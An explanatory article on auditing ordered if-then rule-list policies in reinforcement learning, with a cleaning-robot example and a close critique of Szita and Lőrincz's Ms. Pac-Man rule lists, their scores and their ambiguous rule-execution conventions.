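# If-then rule-list policies: how they are audited and what they cost in task score

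## What is a rule-list policy, and what does it mean to audit one?

A rule-list policy is an ordered list of if-then rules that controls a robot, a game character or some other decision-making program. The program goes down the list, stops at the first rule whose condition holds, and takes that rule's action. Computer scientists also call such a list a decision list. Szita and Lőrincz (2007), in *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies*, trained lists of this kind to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They chose rules because people can easily interpret them and add their own knowledge. Many learned controllers today are neural networks, which hardly anyone would call easy to interpret or add knowledge to.

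### Policies and networks

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward. The program that acts is the *agent*. At each time step it receives an *observation*, which may be only part of the full state of the world, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's goal is to maximise the cumulative reward, or *return* (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's *score* is its average return over many test runs of the task. The *policy* is the mapping from the agent's observations to its actions.

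A *neural policy* computes this mapping with a neural network. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the usual formula. Write the observation as a list of numbers s. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds another row of numbers b, and (except in the last layer) replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called relu:

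h₁ = relu(W₁s + b₁), h₂ = relu(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, N(s) = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The last layer yields one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained four small networks for Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man. Each network has 128 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 18 possible actions, for a total of 13,586 weights. A patient person with the file could follow all 13,440 multiplications behind one decision, but the intermediate numbers do not correspond to anything a person would give as a reason.

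Gross gives an example of how a network's weights can encode the rule "if the first reading is at least 3 and the second is at least 2, select action a", with whole-number readings. To test whether a reading f is at least 3, the network needs two neurons, which compute relu(f − 2) and relu(f − 3). Their difference is 0 for readings up to 2 and 1 from 3 upward. The other reading needs two more neurons, a fifth neuron in the next layer combines the results, and a large weight connects it to action a. This network is relatively easy to interpret because somebody chose its weights deliberately, whereas ordinary training doesn't have to keep one idea in one place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes neurons as often *polysemantic*, meaning that two distinct concepts both strongly activate the same neuron and tampering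 with it changes behaviour related to each. The review defines the term for language models, but there seems little reason to expect game-playing networks to keep concepts more separate.

Language models can read a network's weights to some extent. Kundu showed the weights of the four Atari networks to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which named three of the four games, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts. Results are better with very small networks. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model had to list a network's action after each of fifteen possible histories of an opponent's play, and 34 of its 36 replies were exact. Larger networks are harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a result by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse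 at 3,457. Even when a model names the game or lists the actions correctly, it has not explained why the agent turned left at a particular junction.

### Rules in order

Rivest introduced decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987), while looking for a large class of yes-or-no concepts that a program can learn efficiently from examples. In that paper, a decision list is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a test and a value (0 or 1), and the last test is always true. An object is given the value paired with the first test it passes. Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions are near the top and the broad patterns are further down.

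Put actions in place of the values and the result is a policy:

(c₁, a₁), (c₂, a₂), …, (cₙ, aₙ), default action a₀

Here cᵢ is a condition on the observation and aᵢ is an action. In *first-match order*, the policy takes the action paired with the first true condition. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* applies the same convention to robots. One of its programs drives a robot to a chosen spot with three rules: if the robot is there, do nothing; if it is facing the right way, move; otherwise rotate. Nilsson calls a list *complete* when its conditions together cover every case, which a default action guarantees. More recently, *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that evolves ordered rule lists of this type by mutation and selection. Each condition compares a few readings with thresholds, and a fallback action applies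 when no condition is true.

First-match order means that a rule's written condition is usually not the whole story of when the rule acts. Rule i decides only if its own condition holds and every earlier condition fails. The situations where that is so make up the rule's *effective region*:

Eᵢ = cᵢ AND NOT c₁ AND NOT c₂ AND … AND NOT cᵢ₋₁

The default action applies in the region NOT c₁ AND … AND NOT cₙ. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses the same formula as the constraint that must be true for a rule to fire. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) uses the term "captures" for the same idea. A rule captures a case only if it is the first rule in the list whose condition is true of that case.

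Effective regions never overlap, because each rule's region excludes every case that an earlier condition covers. Together they cover every situation, because the default takes whatever remains. So in any situation, exactly one rule determines what the agent does. A rule's region is empty if earlier rules catch every case its condition covers. Such a rule is *unreachable* and never affects what the agent does, even though it may look sensible in the list.

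### A cleaning robot

Suppose a cleaning robot takes three readings: battery charge in percent, distance to the nearest obstacle in centimetres, and dirt on a scale from 0 to 10. Its policy has three rules and a default.

| Rule | Condition | Action | Effective region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery below 15 | drive to the dock | battery below 15 |
| 2 | obstacle nearer than 20 | turn away | obstacle nearer than 20, battery at least 15 |
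| 3 | dirt above 5 | scrub the spot | dirt above 5, obstacle at 20 or more, battery at least 15 |
| default | (always true) | drive forward | dirt at most 5, obstacle at 20 or more, battery at least 15 |

If the robot's battery is at 60, an obstacle is 80 centimetres away and the dirt reading is 7, only rule 3's condition is true, so the robot scrubs. If the battery is at 10, the obstacle is 12 centimetres away and the dirt reading is still 7, all three conditions are true. Rule 1 comes first, so the robot sets off for the dock despite the obstacle in front of it.

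Whoever wrote the list may not have wanted that. Swapping rules 1 and 2 puts the obstacle test first, so the second robot turns away instead, while the first robot still scrubs. The swap changes decisions only when the battery is below 15 and an obstacle is nearer than 20. In general, swapping two neighbouring rules with different actions changes the decision exactly when both conditions hold and no earlier rule has already decided.

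Swapping two rules that aren't adjacent can also change when the rules between them apply. Exchanging rules 1 and 3 in the original list puts dirt first, obstacles second and the battery last. The robot now scrubs dirty floor even when its battery is nearly flat or a wall is close, but its behaviour on clean floor changes too. With battery 10, obstacle at 12 and dirt 0, it used to head for the dock and now turns away, because the unchanged obstacle rule now comes before the battery rule.

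An unreachable rule is just as easy to write. If placed anywhere below rule 1 of the original list, the rule "if battery below 5, sound the alarm" would never fire, because rule 1 already applies to every battery level below 15.

### Trees and unordered rules

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule list as a restricted decision tree, in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to an action and only the "false" branch goes on to another test. The robot's list is a tree of this kind with three tests.

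The restriction limits a policy less than it appears to, provided that each condition can combine several readings. Rivest proved that lists whose conditions join at most k elementary tests can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more. Any such tree can be converted to a list by writing one rule for each path through it, with all the tests along that path as the rule's condition. As Rivest pointed out, the list has a simpler structure than the tree, but each of its steps is more complex.

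A *rule set* has if-then rules without an order. Two rules with different actions can apply at once, as with the robot that has a flat battery and a chair leg ahead. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva note that because of such overlaps, an unordered set does not in general define a single answer for every input. Somebody has to add a tie-breaking mechanism or write conditions that never conflict.

Some researchers still prefer unordered rules. According to *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), a reader of an ordered list has to understand each rule and how the rules relate, and an honest explanation of one decision must include all the rules that came before. This is a fair complaint. For example, "The robot scrubbed because the dirt reading was above 5" is incomplete, because it leaves out that the battery was not low and nothing was in the way.

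The rules still depend on one another when the order is removed. Rewriting the robot's list as rules that never overlap means writing out each rule's effective region, which increases the number of tests from three to nine. Twenty rules with one test each would need up to 230. The ordered list is shorter because it leaves the extra tests implicit, so the reader has to work them out. Fewer are needed where neighbouring rules share an action, because the order of those rules makes no difference.

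### What an auditor does

Auditing a policy means examining it to find out what it does and whether that is acceptable. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and sorts them by whether they try to explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. For an audit, separating three auditing tasks is more useful, because a policy that makes one task easy can make another hard.

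**Tracing one decision.** To find out why a robot took a particular action, an auditor takes the readings from that moment and goes down the rule list until a condition holds. The further down the list the rule that fired is, the more conditions the auditor has to check. How easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do is called its *simulatability*. To follow a sequence of actions, the auditor traces each one in turn, with the complication that each action affects the next observation.

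**Surveying the whole policy.** The auditor wants to know what the robot does in general, which rules decide most of its actions, and whether any rules can never fire or do something surprising. This requires the rules' effective regions, not just their conditions as written. The auditor also needs some knowledge of which situations come up in practice, since a large region may cover situations that almost never occur.

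**Checking a property over all situations** means checking, for example, that the robot turns away whenever an obstacle is nearer than 20 centimetres. The original list violates this property when the battery is at 10 and an obstacle is at 12 centimetres. Swapping rules 1 and 2 produces a list that satisfies it but violates another property, "whenever the battery is below 15, the robot drives to the dock". No order of the rules can satisfy both properties, because they require different actions in some situations. Test runs can find a counterexample, but they cannot show that none exists unless they cover every case.

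An auditor can check a property of a single moment using only the policy, but many of the properties people care about concern what happens over time, and checking those also requires a model of the environment. Gross gives the example of a robot that must, with probability at least 0.99, avoid collisions until it reaches its goal. An auditor can't verify this from the rule list alone, because it depends on how the robot slides and where the walls are. The safer-looking version of the cleaning robot's list, which puts obstacles first and the battery second, has a similar problem. A robot stuck among chair legs may keep turning until its battery runs out, even though the list's author would have approved each decision.

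### The two claims

The main argument for rule lists is that they are easier to audit than neural policies. Szita and Lőrincz made a version of this argument in 2007, and Shahnazari and colleagues go further, writing that ordered rules ensure "full interpretability". Whether either claim holds may well depend on the task and the length of the list. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that a trained policy often remains too complex for people to understand even after it has been converted into explicit rules. Differences in size can also make comparisons unfair. If an experiment compares six rules with a network of thousands of weights and the rules do better, size may explain as much of the result as format does.

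The other claim is that making a policy readable as a rule list lowers its score. Silva and colleagues state flatly in their introduction that interpretable methods cannot match deep reinforcement learning, then propose a method to close the gap. Shahnazari and colleagues write that earlier evolved policies either grew too complicated to read or became so simple that they performed worse. In practice, the gap is the difference between the average score of the best network anyone trained for a task and that of the best list anyone found. A large gap could therefore mean that no short list plays well, or only that the search for one was poor.

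## How did a short rule list learn to play Ms. Pac-Man?

Szita and Lőrincz wrote the vocabulary of the rules by hand, then used a search program to choose which rules to include and what priority to give each. The resulting lists averaged 8,186 points, about the same as the average for five casual human players. That is a good score for such short lists, though the researchers had done much of the design work before the search began.

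### The game

Their copy of the game covers only the first level. The maze holds 174 dots worth 10 points each and four power dots worth 40. Four ghosts chase Ms. Pac-Man, who has three lives. Eating a power dot turns the ghosts blue for 15 seconds, during which they slow down, run away and become edible. The first blue ghost earns 200 points and the next three earn 400, 800 and 1,600. Each new power dot resets the value to 200. A perfect game is therefore worth

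174 × 10 + 4 × 40 + 4 × (200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600) = 13,900

plus 100 points for each fruit eaten. Blue ghosts account for 12,000 of these points, so an agent that clears every dot but never catches a ghost scores only 1,900.

In the original Pac-Man, the ghosts follow fixed routes, so players can memorise a path that beats them. Szita and Lőrincz made their ghosts head straight for Ms. Pac-Man 80% of the time and move at random otherwise, so the agent has to react to what it observes. It also can't look up the best move for every situation, because the game has about 10⁷⁰ states, according to an estimate in *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, a 2006 preprint of the same study.

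### Observations, modules and priorities

The agent receives ten hand-made observations, each a single number, instead of the screen image. Four are walking distances to the nearest dot, power dot, ghost and blue ghost. Three describe the ghosts as a group: how densely they crowd around Ms. Pac-Man, how far away their midpoint is, and the length of a route through all four. The rest are the distance to the midpoint of the remaining dots, a constant 1 for rules that should always apply, and "junction safety", which compares how soon Ms. Pac-Man and the nearest ghost could reach a junction.

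The paper's definition of junction safety appears to have its sign reversed. If Ms. Pac-Man is n steps from a junction and the nearest ghost is k steps from it, the paper defines safety as n − k and says a negative value means she may not reach the junction. But n − k is negative when she is closer than the ghost. The candidate rules, under which she stops fleeing when safety is high, make sense only if safety is k − n.

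The agent's possible actions are also hand-made. Szita and Lőrincz list ten *action modules*, such as "go towards the nearest power dot", "go towards the nearest blue ghost" and "keep going in the same direction". Several are different ways to avoid ghosts, each with its own weakness. For instance, moving away from the ghosts' midpoint helps against being surrounded but can lead the agent straight into a single ghost. Each module computes a direction in the maze, so the rules don't need to specify left or right.

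A rule's condition compares observations with thresholds, checks whether certain modules are on, or does both. Its action switches one module on or off. One of the hand-written candidates is "if NearestGhost<4 then FromGhost+", which means the agent should start fleeing when a ghost is fewer than four steps away.

Every rule has a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. About every 0.2 seconds of game time, when Ms. Pac-Man has moved one grid cell, the agent checks its rules in order of priority, and the first one that applies switches a module on or off. A module that is on stays on until a rule turns it off or another module of the same priority replaces it. Several modules can therefore be on at once, each with the priority of the rule that switched it on.

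The highest-priority module that is on picks the direction. If it rates two directions as equally good, lower-priority modules break the tie, and if they can't, the agent chooses at random. Suppose fleeing is on at priority 1 and dot-seeking is on at priority 3. If two corridors lead away from the ghost equally well, the agent takes the one that leads to the nearest dot.

A single decision is harder to trace here than in the cleaning robot's list because the direction depends on both the current readings and switches that earlier rules set, perhaps many steps ago. An auditor cannot always work out why Ms. Pac-Man turned left from the readings at that moment alone. The record must also include which modules were on and at what priority.

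### The cross-entropy method

In the main experiment, a list has 30 slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of 42 hand-written candidate rules. There are 43³⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁹, ways to fill the slots. Each slot has a fixed priority, so the search sets a rule's priority by choosing its slot.

Szita and Lőrincz searched this space with the *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999. The method generates candidate solutions, in this case rule lists, at random from a set of probabilities, and gradually shifts those probabilities towards the candidates that scored well. Here, pᵢ is the probability that slot i contains a rule, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that a rule in slot i is candidate rule j. With 30 slots and 42 candidate rules, there are 30 + 30 × 42 = 1,290 probabilities to learn.

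1. Set every pᵢ to 1/2 and every qᵢⱼ to 1/42, so that no rule has an advantage.
2. Generate 1,000 lists at random from these probabilities.
3. Play three games with each list and average the scores.
4. Keep the best 5%, the 50 *elite* lists.
5. Move each probability 60% of the way towards its frequency among the elite (a step size of 0.6).
6. Multiply every pᵢ by 0.98 (the decay), which makes all slots slightly less likely to be filled.
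7. Go back to step 2, for 50 rounds in total.

For a slot, steps 5 and 6 together are

new pᵢ = 0.98 × (0.6 × fᵢ + 0.4 × pᵢ)

where fᵢ is the fraction of elite lists that have a rule in slot i. Suppose pᵢ is 0.5 and 30 of the 50 elite lists fill the slot, so that fᵢ = 0.6. The step gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, and the decay brings this down to about 0.549. The rule probabilities follow the same formula without the decay. If candidate j has a frequency of 0.2 in that slot among the elite, qᵢⱼ jumps from 0.024 to about 0.13 in one round.

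The method's name comes from the way it picks new probabilities. Among all the settings available, it looks for the one whose distribution is closest to the elite lists, with cross-entropy as the measure of distance. In practice this means making the elite lists as probable as possible. For a slot that 30 of 50 elite lists fill, the search has to maximise

30 log p + 20 log(1 − p)

and the maximum is at p = 30/50. So the ideal new probability is simply the elite frequency, and the computer only has to count.

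The step size matters because scores in this game are very noisy. Some of the 50 elite lists are there because they had three lucky games. Keeping 40% of the old probability stops one lucky round from erasing the progress from earlier rounds.

The decay keeps the lists short. By the formula above, a slot's probability stays constant only if the elite lists fill the slot about 3.4% more often than expected from that probability. A rule that does not affect the score has no such advantage, so its slot tends to empty over the rounds. Szita and Lőrincz report that stronger decay removed useful rules too often, while weaker decay left the scores unchanged but the lists full of unnecessary rules. With hand-written candidate rules, the learned lists in the preprint averaged 8.0 rules.

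One training run takes 150,000 games. After 50 rounds, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so it is clear which list the search has settled on.

In a second experiment, Szita and Lőrincz replaced the hand-written rules with randomly generated ones, giving each of 100 slots its own pool of 100 rules. Each rule had two conditions and switched a random module on or off. Its thresholds came from a set of five values per observation, which divided the readings from 100 sample games into equal parts. The observations and modules were the same human-written ones as before.

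### The scores

Szita and Lőrincz ran each learning experiment ten times and tested each resulting list on 50 games. They also tested a complete list they had written by trial and error, and lists of ten hand-written rules drawn at random with random priorities. Five people who had played Pac-Man or similar games, none of them an expert, also played 20 games each.

| Policy | Average score | Lower and upper quartiles |
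|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, hand-written candidates | 8,186 | 6,682 to 9,369 |
| Five people | 8,064 | 5,700 to 10,665 |
| Fully hand-coded list | 7,547 | 6,190 to 9,045 |
| Cross-entropy, random candidates | 6,382 | 6,147 to 6,451 |
| Cross-entropy, hand-written candidates, one module at a time | 5,631 | 5,705 to 5,982 |
| Gradient search, hand-written candidates | 5,449 | 4,843 to 6,090 |
| Cross-entropy, random candidates, one module at a time | 5,417 | 5,319 to 5,914 |
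| Gradient search, hand-written candidates, one module at a time | 4,415 | 3,835 to 5,364 |
| Gradient search, random candidates | 4,135 | 3,356 to 5,233 |
| Gradient search, random candidates, one module at a time | 2,267 | 1,770 to 2,694 |
| Random choice of hand-written rules | 676 | 140 to 940 |

Half of the scores lie between the two quartiles. In one row, the average is below the lower quartile because a few very low scores pulled it down.

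### Where the points come from

Most of the performance seems to come from the vocabulary that people designed. Random rules built from that vocabulary and selected by the search reached 78% of the top average without any hand-written rules. In the runs that allowed only one module at a time, the best list averaged 6,041 points with two rules, one for seeking power dots and one for chasing blue ghosts. Two rules can score that high only because a module like "go towards the nearest blue ghost" already contains most of the skill.

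The vocabulary is not enough on its own, since random policies scored only 676 points. A person or a search algorithm has to choose the rules and their priorities. It is hard to say exactly how much the vocabulary contributes, because no experiment replaced it with raw positions and four directions.

Szita and Lőrincz argue that standard test problems contain human concepts too, and that "go north" is essentially on the same level as "go towards the nearest power dot". This seems to understate how much the modules help. The power-dot module has route-finding built in, while an agent that can only go north, south, east or west still has to learn to get around the walls.

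Learning adds 639 points to the hand-coded list's score, or about 8%. Each average covers 500 test games, so the gain is probably not just luck in the games, but its size depends heavily on how good the hand-coded list was. In the preprint, the learned lists averaged 7,636 and the hand-coded list 5,670, a 35% gain. The hand-coded list in the 2007 paper has one rule fewer but is otherwise the same, and it scores 1,877 points more, about three times what learning adds in that paper. The deleted rule may not explain the whole rise, since random policies also improved, from 257 to 676, which suggests that other details of the program changed too.

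A later result from the same group also calls for caution about the 8%. In *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World*, Matuz and Lőrincz (2011) used the same kind of rules and the same search method on a Pac-Man program from the internet. Their policy averaged 6,680 points, 18% below the 2007 figure. It used only six combinations of modules and lost an average of 2.82 of its three lives. When they added a simplified model of the game that let the agent look 45 steps ahead, the average loss fell to 1.25 lives and the score rose to 7,130. Looking only four steps ahead lowered the score to 4,622.

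The choice of search method made a much larger difference than 8%. Szita and Lőrincz also tested a simple form of hill climbing, which they call stochastic gradient search. It starts from one random list of six rules, makes 100 mutated copies, continues with the best copy, and repeats this 500 times. Like the cross-entropy method, it tries 50,000 lists in total. With the hand-written candidates it averaged 5,449 points, 2,737 less than the cross-entropy method and well below the list that people wrote without any learning. The hill climber's score therefore greatly understates how well short rule lists can play this game. Szita and Lőrincz think that careful tuning could narrow the gap between the two methods.

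Running several modules at once also raised the average score. When switching on one module switched off all the others, the average fell by 31% with hand-written candidates and by 15% with random ones. An agent that can do only one thing at a time has to choose between chasing ghosts and staying alive. Since ghosts bring most of the points, the best list under this restriction ignored safety. Part of the lists' success therefore comes from the ability to run modules together, which an ordinary decision list doesn't have.

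All the policies average far below the maximum score of 13,900, though some games with learned lists reached it in the preprint. The main problem is catching the fourth ghost after each power dot. An agent that plays perfectly but catches only three each time scores 13,900 − 4 × 1,600 = 7,500. To catch all four in 15 seconds, a player has to lure them close together before eating the power dot, as experienced humans deliberately do.

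In the preprint, Szita and Lőrincz attributed the lack of luring to the rule vocabulary, which had no observation measuring how scattered the ghosts were. The 2007 version includes one, the length of a tour of all four ghosts, but luring still didn't appear in any experiment, so the missing observation was not the only obstacle. Luring takes several coordinated steps that are rewarded only at the end, and a search that builds lists from randomly chosen rules may rarely find the right combination.

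### The human players

The learned lists beat the human average by 122 points, or 1.5%. That lead is tiny compared with the spread of the human scores, half of which fell between 5,700 and 10,665. Those quartiles give the human average a standard error of roughly 370 points, three times the lead, and this estimate treats the 100 games as independent even though only five people played them. The human scores also varied more than those of the learned lists and had a higher upper quartile.

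The conditions weren't quite equal either. The people played an open-source version of the game, and the agents played a re-implementation of it. According to the preprint, people could collect fruit for 100 points and the agents could not. Both papers give a human average of 8,064, so they probably used the same human games. Fruit would have raised the human scores a little, perhaps by as much as the whole gap between the people and the agents. "About as good as a casual player" is a fair description of the learned lists. The 2007 paper's conclusion that they scored better than average human players matches the numbers but overstates the result.

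### The neural comparison

Szita and Lőrincz cite a neural policy for the full game that Simon Lucas published in 2005, which averaged 4,781 points over 100 games. Lucas trained a neural network to rate each location that Ms. Pac-Man could move to next, and the agent went to the highest-rated one. He evolved the network's weights by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the versions that played best. The best networks often cleared the first level and, in his judgement, played like a reasonable human novice.

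The learned rule lists scored more than 3,400 points higher than the network, but the two programs played different versions of the game. In *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*, a survey that Lucas co-wrote, Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe his simulator as his own implementation, with aggressive ghosts that occasionally all reverse direction at once. Szita and Lőrincz's ghosts never turn back. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues deliberately leave out scores from individual papers because they consider such comparisons misleading when the implementations differ. In *Evolving a Ms. PacMan Controller using Grammatical Evolution*, Galván-López, Swafford and colleagues (2010) decline to compare earlier approaches for similar reasons. The version of Lucas's simulator that they used gives Ms. Pac-Man only one life. If that was already true in 2005, the network had a third as many lives as the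 rule lists.

Lucas's network also received hand-made inputs, so the comparison isn't between human-designed rules and a network that learned everything from scratch. *Learning to Play Games*, a conference tutorial by Lucas (2008), lists the inputs he was then using for each candidate location: the distances to the nearest ghost, edible ghost, dot and power dot. Szita and Lőrincz's agent received the same four distances, measured from its own position, along with several other observations. It also had ready-made modules for chasing and fleeing, while the network had to produce such behaviour one step at a time.

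Another result in the tutorial suggests that the inputs mattered more than the format. Lucas also tried replacing the network with a table that interpolates between stored values. Given the same inputs, the networks and the tables both reached a mean best score of about 3,700 over ten runs each, and he concluded that the input features needed more design effort. The rule lists may therefore have scored higher more because of their richer vocabulary than because they were rules. The network was also a small one from 2005, and Rohlfshagen and colleagues mention a later neural method that outscored human players on the Atari version of the game.

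### An untested claim

Szita and Lőrincz measured scores carefully, but they did not measure whether people can understand the lists. They conclude that such policies are "easy to interpret and analyze", and as evidence they print a few lists and explain each in a paragraph or so. They were the readers most likely to find the lists easy, because they had invented the vocabulary and watched the agents play. They did not ask anyone else to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move from a list or find a mistake in one, or to try the same tasks with a neural policy for comparison. A newcomer would first have to learn how the modules stay on and share control. Anyone who took the printed definition of junction safety literally would reverse the meaning of every rule that uses it.

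## What can an auditor find by reading a rule list?

Reading a policy can expose faults that go unnoticed when the score is high, such as depending on the wrong input. To read it properly, an auditor must also know how the program executes the rules and what each input measures. Szita and Lőrincz's best Ms. Pac-Man list has only six rules, yet it is hard to say what it does.

### The best learned list

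This list averaged 9,480 points over 50 games. Szita and Lőrincz print it in a compact code, and the table shows it in plain words. The last column assumes first-match order, which is how they say the program works.

| Rule | Priority | Condition | Effect | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nearest ghost fewer than 3 steps away | start fleeing | whenever its condition holds |
| 2 | 1 | junction safety above 3 | stop fleeing | whenever its condition holds |
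| 3 | 2 | no blue ghost | start seeking power dots | no blue ghost, nearest ghost at 3 steps or more, safety at most 3 |
| 4 | 2 | at least one blue ghost | start chasing blue ghosts | a blue ghost, nearest ghost at 3 steps or more, safety at most 3 |
| 5 | 2 | ghost density below 1.5 and a power dot fewer than 5 steps away | start avoiding power dots | never |
| 6 | 3 | always true | start heading for the centre of the dots | never |

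Rules 1 and 2 never apply at the same time. Suppose the nearest ghost is d steps from Ms. Pac-Man and she is n steps from a junction. That ghost could reach the junction by passing through her position, which takes d + n steps, so the distance k from the junction to its nearest ghost is at most d + n. The safety, k − n, is therefore at most d. If safety is above 3, every ghost is more than 3 steps away, so swapping the two rules would not change the policy's behavior.

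Rules 3 and 4 only test whether a blue ghost exists. They compare the distance to a blue ghost with 99, and that distance is at most 41 when there is one and infinite when there is none. One of the two conditions therefore always holds, and because the agent follows the first rule that matches, it never reaches rules 5 and 6.

Yet Szita and Lőrincz write that rule 6 is in effect "only when the previous rules can not decide on a direction", for example near the end of a game, when no power dots are left and no ghost is blue. But rule 3's condition holds in that situation, so a first-match agent would stop at rule 3 and never switch on the module that heads for the centre of the dots. With nothing to aim for, it would move at random. The description only makes sense if rule 6 has already switched its module on, so that the module can break ties at the lowest priority.

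### What the program probably did

Szita and Lőrincz state first-match order in the text of the 2007 paper and again in a figure caption, but their scores suggest that the program did something else. In their hand-coded list, rules 3 and 4 test for blue ghosts and between them cover every case, so the four rules below them would be unreachable under first-match order. Those four include the only rule that sends Ms. Pac-Man to a power dot. Without it, she would flee ghosts, chase any blue ones and otherwise wander at random, reaching the dots that turn ghosts blue only by chance. Such an agent could hardly average the reported 7,547 points when everything except blue ghosts is worth 1,900 in total. Szita and Lőrincz also call one of the four rules, which keeps her moving in the same direction, "surprisingly effective".

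The learned list raises the same doubt. Just after Ms. Pac-Man eats a power dot, all four ghosts are blue. If rules 1 and 2 count blue ghosts, rule 1 makes her flee from any blue ghost she has nearly caught. If they ignore blue ghosts, nothing threatens any junction, so rule 2 applies at every step and she never reaches rule 4, which starts the chase. Unless the two rules treat blue ghosts differently, an average of 9,480 points is very hard to explain.

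If the agent instead goes through the whole list at every decision and carries out every rule whose condition holds, rule 6 works as described. Rule 5 also works and overrides rules 3 and 4, because a newly switched-on module replaces any other module of the same priority. For example, when no ghost is blue, ghost density is low, safety is 2 and a power dot is four steps away, a first-match agent moves Ms. Pac-Man toward the dot, while an agent that carries out every true rule moves her away from it.

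This second convention doesn't explain everything either. In the hand-coded list, the rule that seeks power dots would usually replace the "same direction" module within the same pass, so the "surprisingly effective" rule would have little effect. The 2006 preprint by Szita and Lőrincz describes a third convention, in which two modules of equal priority that disagree don't replace each other, and lower-priority modules decide. Matuz and Lőrincz wrote in 2011 that only a few rules can be "concurrently active", which could refer to either the rules or the modules they leave switched on.

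An auditor therefore needs to know exactly how the program executes the rules, as well as their text. The program's source code would show this, and a log of which rules fire during a single game might too. The paper's table of action modules also omits the module used in Rule 6. Szita and Lőrincz say the rule looks for ordinary dots, but that could mean heading for the nearest dot or for the centre of the remaining dots.

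A neural policy's weights and formula fix its action for every input, so it has no such ambiguity. But an auditor can't read a rule like rule 5 in it and compare that rule with the agent's behaviour. To learn whether a network avoids power dots while the ghosts are scattered, the auditor would have to set up or record many such moments and count how often it avoids them.

### Same readings, different moves

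Even once the convention is settled, the current readings don't determine the move. Suppose the nearest ghost is five steps away, junction safety is 2 and no ghost is blue. Then neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies. Ms. Pac-Man is still fleeing if a ghost recently came within two steps and no safe junction has appeared since. Otherwise she is heading for a power dot, though all ten observations can be the same in both cases.

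This design is sensible because fleeing starts at one threshold and stops at another, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth when a ghost is around three steps away. Under first-match order, once rule 3 or 4 has fired for the first time, the agent is either fleeing or not, with either power dots or blue ghosts as its target. An auditor can write out what the agent does in each of these four combinations.

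An ordinary feedforward network is easier to test in this respect, because the same input always produces the same action. Networks with internal memory lack this advantage.

### Conditions that do nothing

The best list built from random rules averaged 7,199 points. It has seven rules with two conditions each, and several of the conditions have no effect.

| Rule | Priority | Conditions as learned | Effect | Conditions that matter |
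|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | safety above 2.5; ghost-density module off | stop fleeing | safety above 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | ghost nearer than 6; safety below 1 | start fleeing | both |
| 3 | 1 | ghost farther than 6; ghost-midpoint module off | start chasing blue ghosts | ghost farther than 6 |
| 4 | 2 | chasing off; centre of dots farther than 20 | start chasing blue ghosts | both |
| 5 | 2 | chasing off; at least one blue ghost | start chasing blue ghosts | both |
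| 6 | 2 | nearest dot farther than 1; ghosts' midpoint farther than 0 | keep direction | nearest dot farther than 1 |
| 7 | 3 | ghost-free-area module off; nearest-dot module off | start seeking power dots | none |

Szita and Lőrincz point out four conditions that are always true, all of the form "this module is off". To see this, a reader has to check all seven rules and notice that none of them switches those modules on. Rule 7 has no condition that can fail. The second condition in rule 6 is almost always true, failing only when Ms. Pac-Man is exactly at the ghosts' midpoint.

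The decay in the search acts on whole rules, so it could not remove idle conditions inside useful rules.

Rule 3 is misleading even after the clean-up. It applies whether or not there are any blue ghosts, though it looks like a rule for catching them. When there are none, the chasing module outputs no direction, so the rule acts as a second "stop fleeing" rule by cancelling fleeing, which has the same priority.

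Rule 4 is even stranger, because it is hard to see why the distance to the centre of the dots should matter for chasing ghosts. An auditor can't tell by reading the rule whether this condition helps or is left over from the random draw. To find out, they would have to delete the rule and replay the games, which is also how one would test whether part of a network matters. The scores are so noisy that this could take hundreds of games.

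### The drone that never flies south

A readable policy sometimes shows what was peculiar about its training. Silva and colleagues trained drones to follow simulated wildfires on a map of 500 by 500 cells. Two fires spread slowly from the south-east to the north-west, and two drones start at random positions. Each drone receives six inputs: how far north and west each fire is, and which fire is closer. It can fly north, east, south or west, or do nothing, and the reward is higher the closer the drones stay to the fires.

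The best readable policy, a decision tree, never sends a drone south or east. It checks the northward and westward distances and moves the drone in those directions. Silva and colleagues explain that this reflects how the fires move. A drone behind a fire has to fly north or west to catch up, and a drone ahead of it can wait.

The policy would fail outside this simulator if the wind drove a fire to the south-east, because no branch of the tree ends in "fly south". A drone hovering above the fire would fall further behind with every step, even though it would have the information it needed, since a negative northward distance means that the fire lies to the south. Silva and colleagues did not test such a fire, but an auditor can predict the failure by reading the tree. The printed tree is a pruned version, so this conclusion depends on the pruning having removed only redundant tests, as they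 say it did.

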